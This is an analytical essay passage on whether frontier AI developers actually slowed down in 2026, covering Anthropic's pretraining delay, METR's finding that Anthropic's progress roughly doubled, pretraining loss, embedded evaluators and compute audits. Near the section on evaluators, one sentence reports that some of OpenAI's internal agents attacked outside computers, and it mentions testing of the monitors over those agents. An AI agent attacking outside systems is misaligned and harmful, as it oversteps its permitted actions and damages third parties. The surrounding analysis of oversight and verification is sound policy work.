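Faking the delay would also have risked exposure. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, and many of them would know whether work had stopped. More than 100 people were changing jobs because of the new priorities. In the LessWrong discussion of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader expected a whistleblower to expose a false pause. Another thought Anthropic wouldn't throw away trust for so small a gain unless superintelligence was only months away. On the second reader's view, an announced pause is least reliable near the end of a race, when rivals would most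 need to trust it.

The main objection is that outsiders could not check the delay against the original November date, because Anthropic had not published it. Anthropic also hasn't published a test for deciding when security and alignment are good enough to resume, so it alone will judge when they are.

Another LessWrong reader wondered whether the gap was part of a natural cycle. Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and planned to spend the next weeks improving them, in which case the delay would have set the company back very little. Amodei acknowledged in a note to his essay that smaller-scale research had continued and would make up some of the lost time, but by no means all. The delay didn't leave Anthropic's chips idle either. The company had agreed to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it can't cancel,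 and it could use that capacity to serve customers or refine existing models during the delay.

Anthropic also kept releasing products. Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out ten days before the share listing. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* notes that Opus 5.5 followed OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra, so Anthropic may have been responding to a competitor, which a cautious developer in an assurance game would also do. The releases show that Anthropic was not prepared to give up current sales to persuade rivals that it was slowing, but they don't show that the pretraining delay was false.

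Delaying a model to improve security is weak evidence that a developer cares about anyone else's safety, because a reckless developer would also want to stop thieves from copying its most valuable model. Delaying it to work on alignment is somewhat better evidence, though developers also have a commercial reason to do this, since customers prefer models that do what they intend.

Suppose Google initially thinks Anthropic is equally likely to be cautious or reckless. It expects a cautious developer to delay in these circumstances 80% of the time and a reckless one 40% of the time, since either might want to protect its weights. The delay should then raise Google's estimate that Anthropic is cautious from 50% to 67%. If Google thought a reckless developer would delay only 10% of the time, its estimate would rise to 89%. Anthropic could move rivals' estimates towards 89% by letting an auditor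 confirm the original schedule, the criteria for resuming and how Anthropic used the chips during the delay.

Share prices reveal little about the cost of the delay. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% early on 30 November, which Tech Trenches took as a sign that investors did not regard a six-week delay as a cost. But investors had known since October about a delay of more than a month. Tech Trenches also points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day.

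The evidence suggests that Anthropic made a real but modest sacrifice. It is a smaller signal than the Mythos delay was, but a better one about research. It gives little evidence of whether Anthropic would wait six months, or wait at all while a rival was overtaking it.

### The incumbency objection

Critics suspect that the large developers want rules in order to keep newcomers out. In 2025, Sacks had accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to serve themselves. On the evening Amodei's first essay came out, he challenged Anthropic and OpenAI to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know the proposal was another bid for capture or an election-season trick.

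The best economic argument for this charge is that fixed costs weigh more heavily on smaller companies. If testing, auditing and evaluators cost a company $100 million a year, that would be about 0.3% of Anthropic's $35 billion revenue over the year to September, but 10% of the revenue of a challenger earning $1 billion. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued that rules written for companies with large legal teams would let incumbents shut out new competitors.

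Amodei's proposed law would apply only to developers at or near the frontier, which answers part of this complaint. Argil would not have to comply just because it sold AI video. But a company trying to reach the frontier would still take on the costs just as it became a serious competitor.

Unlike a fixed cost, a waiting period falls most heavily on companies with the newest and strongest models, and it gives companies further behind time to catch up. An incumbent that only wanted protection from competition would have little reason to propose a waiting period. But it might accept a short wait in exchange for expensive testing rules that kept challengers away, so the effect on competition depends on the whole law.

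In another reply, summarised by UA.News, the economist Alex Tabarrok argues that real regulatory capture usually happens slowly and behind closed doors, whereas the debate about AI is public and most people are wary of the industry. But some of Anthropic's lobbying was private until October, when Politico reported on a draft bill that the company had been promoting in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have allowed only the Commerce Department to ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The bill would also have overridden some state safety rules.

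That draft damages Anthropic's credibility because it suggests that the company privately wanted weaker rules than Amodei later requested in public. But it is hard to reconcile with the accusation that Anthropic planned to use heavy regulation to shut out challengers, because a high bar for intervention would protect new developers as well as established ones.

After the leak, an Anthropic policy lead promised to revise the section on state law. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that by 30 November Amodei wanted federal law to be "primarily" a minimum that states could exceed. He also opposed letting companies escape liability for harm merely by complying with the law. Mowshowitz, who criticises much of Anthropic's strategy, agreed with him on both points. A company that wanted regulation to protect it would normally ask for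 federal law to override stricter state laws and for compliance to limit its liability.

Le Pogam also objected that Amodei's plan depends on trustworthy officials. An agency with the power to stop a model could misuse that power for political ends. This danger would remain even if the rules did not help incumbents. Requiring the regulator to publish its criteria and allow appeals would reduce the danger more than exempting small companies would.

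### Those who did not slow

Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, Freedom Bunker noted. The day before Amodei's second essay, Google DeepMind attributed some of Gemini's recent gains to AI helping to improve itself, the process Amodei wanted Congress to restrain. Google had broken no promise, because Hassabis had endorsed a direction without specifying a pace and the accord it signed does not restrict releases. Its conduct shows that rivals could infer little about what it would do next from Hassabis's endorsement or the accord.

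Meta also signed the accord, but did not respond when TheWrap asked about Amodei's proposal. Alphabet and Meta can both fund AI with income from their other businesses. In July, Alphabet raised its planned capital spending for 2026 to between $195 billion and $205 billion, and Meta raised the lower end of its range to $130 billion. Spending on that scale gives them the means to exploit a rival's pause, and neither had announced a matching pause.

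Chinese developers made no comparable pledge, and DeepSeek did not reply to TheWrap either. Amodei argued that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows, because if American companies slowed by more than that, Chinese projects would overtake them and endanger national security.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, so a six-week delay by the leading American company would use up about a fifth of the gap if the Chinese kept their pace. They might slow down too, because they benefit from following American work closely, for example by training on American models' answers or copying efficiency gains that American companies have already proved. The article calls this drafting, after the way a cyclist saves energy by riding behind another, and estimates that without it Chinese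 developers would be 13 to 14 months behind.

If American companies held back each release for an extra six months, their Chinese rivals would wait six months longer for new models to learn from, so the true gap might stay the same or even widen. Limits on computing power or AI-run research would shrink the American lead, though some of it would probably survive, according to the article. Anthropic's pause on general releases resembles the release delay, while its pretraining delay is closer to the limits on computing power and research. American companies may therefore be able to slow down more than Amodei's simple comparison implies, but this depends on how much the Chinese companies gain from drafting, which is difficult to measure.

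Trump was the most important opponent, because the strongest proposals depended on legislation, which he could veto. Asked about Amodei's first essay, he blamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that he said would not happen, and said "whoever wins with AI wins". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, warned that emergency legislation would mean losing the race to China. Amodei's speed limit had no bill number or sponsor when he proposed it.

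The balance of power in Washington was about to change after the midterm elections, and pressure for restrictions was growing. The new Congress was due to meet in January, the same month Anthropic planned to decide whether it could begin pretraining its next model.

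## Measurements of whether developers have slowed

By December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both reported interrupting their training. A rival deciding whether to do the same would want to know whether either company had slowed down, but outsiders can't observe a developer's pace directly. They see when it releases models, how those models score on tests, and any internal figures it chooses to publish, and a developer can look slow on any of these while moving fast.

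### Release dates and benchmark scores

Release dates are the easiest evidence to observe, but they are also the easiest for a developer to control. A developer that wants to look slow can finish a model, let its own researchers use it and release nothing. Between July and October 2026, Anthropic finished training three models that were still unreleased when the evaluation group METR described them in November, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A rival counting only launches would have missed all three. Launches can also make a developer look faster than it is, because several products can come out of one large training run.

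Test scores are more informative. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmark results into a single scale. Epoch AI, the research group that maintains it, found that the best score from any company began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. This roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, five points above the previous record. At 14 points a year, a five-point gain would take about four months.

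A single model's score can be very uncertain, however. METR's best-known measure is the length of task a model can complete, based on how long the task takes a human. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a wide confidence interval (5 to 66 hours) because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. Results also depend on the test. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three of the four measures it examined, but not on WeirdML V2, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

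Public scores can also lag behind the models a company has internally. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, pointed out that developers have stronger unreleased models and can run them with far more computing power than customers can. Mowshowitz adds that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. The faster trend becomes clear only when the internal models are included.

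### METR's study of Anthropic

Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Chan and Huamani of the Associated Press reported the finding in November 2026 in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR's researchers examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys and spending on AI agents, and they interviewed about 15 people.

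METR's main calculation uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. After October 2025, scores rose at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7, and METR's is higher because it includes newer unreleased models. After weighing all its evidence, METR judged that the pace had roughly doubled, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

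METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. Its best guess, which it considers very uncertain, was that about 80% of the speed-up came from using AI in research, mostly as an assistant to human researchers. On the simplest reading, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI.

Employees using the strongest internal model gave much higher estimates in informal polls, saying it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Even accurate estimates of individual productivity would not measure how fast the company is working. If AI made half of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the work as a whole would go only about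 1.8 times as fast.

Counting code has a similar problem. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Thomas Kwa argued in METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, the figure still implies that coding agents more than double what an individual researcher achieves. Staff numbers can overstate a slowdown. Moving researchers from capabilities to safety, as Anthropic did in the autumn, slows capability research less if AI agents take over some of their former work.

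METR's index covers tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and progress on messier work may be slower. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real research than benchmark trends suggest. But Naam objects mainly to forecasts of how capable AI will become, and this objection doesn't rule out a doubling from a lower starting point. METR also warned that the earlier growth rate might have been unusually low, which would inflate the ratio.

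The study also exposed a problem with Anthropic's public account. In August, the company acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the report put the central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. It concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

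The factor of two matters because Anthropic, in its safety policy, makes extra promises for models that could produce two years of progress in one. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks the company has already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". A company that judges its own speed has an incentive to conclude that it is just below such a threshold, which is a good reason to have outsiders check.

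### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss, the logarithm of perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record in its *Perplexity and Intelligence*. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, the test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's code, which the company keeps out of training.

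| Model or range | Loss | Perplexity, if the logarithm is natural |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 |

METR calculated from OpenAI's data that pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025 (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, November 2026). Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the resources used in training, would suggest a slowdown. Pachocki attributes the change mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation, though AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of the newest models.

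The ratio is so large partly because the earlier decline was so slow. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* observes that loss differed little between GPT-4, released in March 2023, and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Yet OpenAI's models improved greatly in that time, mainly through reasoning and later stages of training. By METR's estimate, GPT-4 could complete tasks that took a programmer 4 minutes, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, could complete tasks that took 3 hours. A developer bound only by a limit on loss could have made this progress without getting much closer to the limit.

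Pachocki knows that loss doesn't capture these gains, and wants the industry's limits to be based on other measures as well. Developers could exceed the first limit only after reaching a concrete safety milestone, such as developing a successor to the current practice of monitoring models' written reasoning.

Setting the limits would be difficult because nobody knows the lowest loss that any model could achieve. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38% of the avoidable loss if that minimum were 0.6, but only 13% if it were 0.3. Near the minimum, a small improvement in loss could bring a large improvement in ability, so a developer might appear to be slowing down just as its models were becoming much more capable.

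Companies would also need a common test. Microsoft reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to that of the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. The two losses are comparable because Microsoft has access to OpenAI's test text and uses the same tokenizer, the program that divides text into the pieces a model predicts. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, suggested that other companies might instead report bits per byte, which adjusts for different tokenizers. They would still need neutral test text that none of them had trained on.

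### Why the measurements disagree

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen steadily. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

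| Measurement | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR, using Anthropic's internal index | Since October 2025, against the earlier trend | 1.9 times as fast |
| METR, using OpenAI's loss record | Since early 2026, against 2022–2025 | About 7 times as fast |
| Epoch AI, best score from any company | From April 2024, against the previous two years | 1.9 times as fast |
| Google DeepMind, using its own index | Recent progress, against its earlier trend | No significant speed-up |

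These results can all be correct, because they cover different companies and use different baselines, and loss measures only one stage of development. Most of METR's baseline, the period before October 2025, came after the acceleration Epoch AI found in April 2024. A company that sped up in 2024 and then held steady would therefore look much faster in Epoch AI's comparison and unchanged in METR's. The ratios also measure different quantities, so a sevenfold change in the rate at which loss falls does not mean that OpenAI is developing useful abilities seven times as fast.

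Companies can also change their accounts quickly. In late November, The News International reported that Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains. A rival with only these public statements can't tell whether the company started to benefit more from AI after October or whether its steady index missed the change.

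### Faster development and broken promises

METR's finding is in tension with Amodei's call for a slowdown, but it doesn't show that Anthropic broke a promise. In September, Amodei committed the company only to admitting outside evaluators, and said that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. Anthropic's share prospectus, quoted by Mowshowitz, also says his call "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

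The dates also make the study a poor test of restraint. Only 47 days passed between Amodei's essay and the end of METR's work, and any model Anthropic finished in that time depended on research and training already under way. If Anthropic had advanced at twice the old rate until the essay appeared and then stopped completely, its average for the year would still have been about 1.7 times the old rate, well within METR's confidence interval. METR also finished before November, when Anthropic was due to begin delaying pretraining.

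A developer can move faster than it used to and still be slower than it would have been without restraint. If AI would have raised Anthropic's pace to 2.5 times the old rate and restraint held it to 1.9 times, the company would have given up 24% of its potential speed while still moving almost twice as fast as before. Nobody can observe how fast the company would have moved without restraint.

Forecasts could partly fill this gap. Anthropic showed METR its predictions for a future model's test results. An evaluator who recorded such predictions before a company announced a slowdown could later compare them with the actual results. Results below the forecast would suggest restraint, but disappointing research would also produce them. A company that expected the comparison could also inflate its forecasts.

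### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei proposed checking a slowdown with embedded evaluators, outsiders who would have ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training methods as well as its finished models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had begun working in its offices with company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings. Altman has made a similar promise, but no other developer is publicly known to have started a comparable arrangement. METR has done narrower work with OpenAI, including testing the systems that monitor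 OpenAI's internal agents and investigating the incident in which some of those agents attacked outside computers.

The study of Anthropic's speed was separate from this arrangement, but it shows how much publication rights matter. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. METR could publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and say whether a finding depended on that material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a few cases, it had also withheld information from METR.

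Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drove the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. Arms control has the same difficulty. Gan cites the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms agreements are rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security.

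A rival therefore has to take METR's word for much of what it found. METR doesn't accept payment for evaluations, but AI companies give it free access to their models. A company that disliked its conclusions could decline to invite it back. A bank supervisor has legal powers that an invited evaluator lacks. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

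Embedded evaluators could help rivals most by certifying narrow facts. They could confirm that Anthropic had not begun pretraining its next model before January, or that it had kept a new model out of capability research for 14 days. A yes or no answer would reveal no research methods, so the company would have little reason to redact it. Evaluators can't certify that a company is moving more slowly than it would without its pledge, or that it will keep that pledge next month.

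Evaluators also can't be certain that they have seen every project. Suppose Google thinks there is a 30% chance that Anthropic is training a model in secret, and that evaluators would discover such a project 70% of the time. If they report finding none, the chance falls to 11%. But if Anthropic could make them leave a secret project out of their report, Google would learn nothing from a report that didn't mention one. The right to publish bad news is therefore as important as access. A company also learns nothing about its rivals from its own evaluators, so a mutual slowdown would need evaluators with similar rights in each company.

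### Reporting computing power

Records of computing power would be easier to compare between companies. Gan describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project for a joint pause by the United States and China. Each side would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and all training would take place in audited clusters. Developers could make similar declarations to a regulator or a shared auditor. Large data centres are hard to hide, and an auditor could count chips without reading a company's research.

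A chip count shows what a developer could do, but the same chips can serve customers, improve capabilities or support safety research. In Gan's model, the speed of capability research rises with the square root of the computing power it receives. A developer that secretly raised capability research's share of its computing power from 25% to 50% would make that research 41% faster without buying more chips. An auditor would need records of what each cluster was running and would have to decide whether work the company described as safety research was also improving its models' capabilities.

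Better algorithms create a larger gap in what tracking compute can detect. Faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's speed-up, so a monitor that tracked only training compute could have missed a doubling in the pace of development. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, writing in a personal capacity and quoted by Mowshowitz, thought efficiency gains were a very large part of the acceleration. Tenobrus considered loss a much better basis for pacing than compute alone, though perhaps not exactly the right one.

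Measuring computing power can also make a developer seem to be moving faster than it is. In Gan's model, chips keep accumulating during a pause, so a company could be keeping its promise to pause while its data centres grew rapidly.

Auditing and embedded evaluation would cover some of each other's weaknesses. Computing records could reveal a large training run that the company had not shown its evaluators, and the evaluators could find out what an unexplained run was for. Neither would reliably detect a better training method that researchers had discovered in small experiments but not yet used in a large run.
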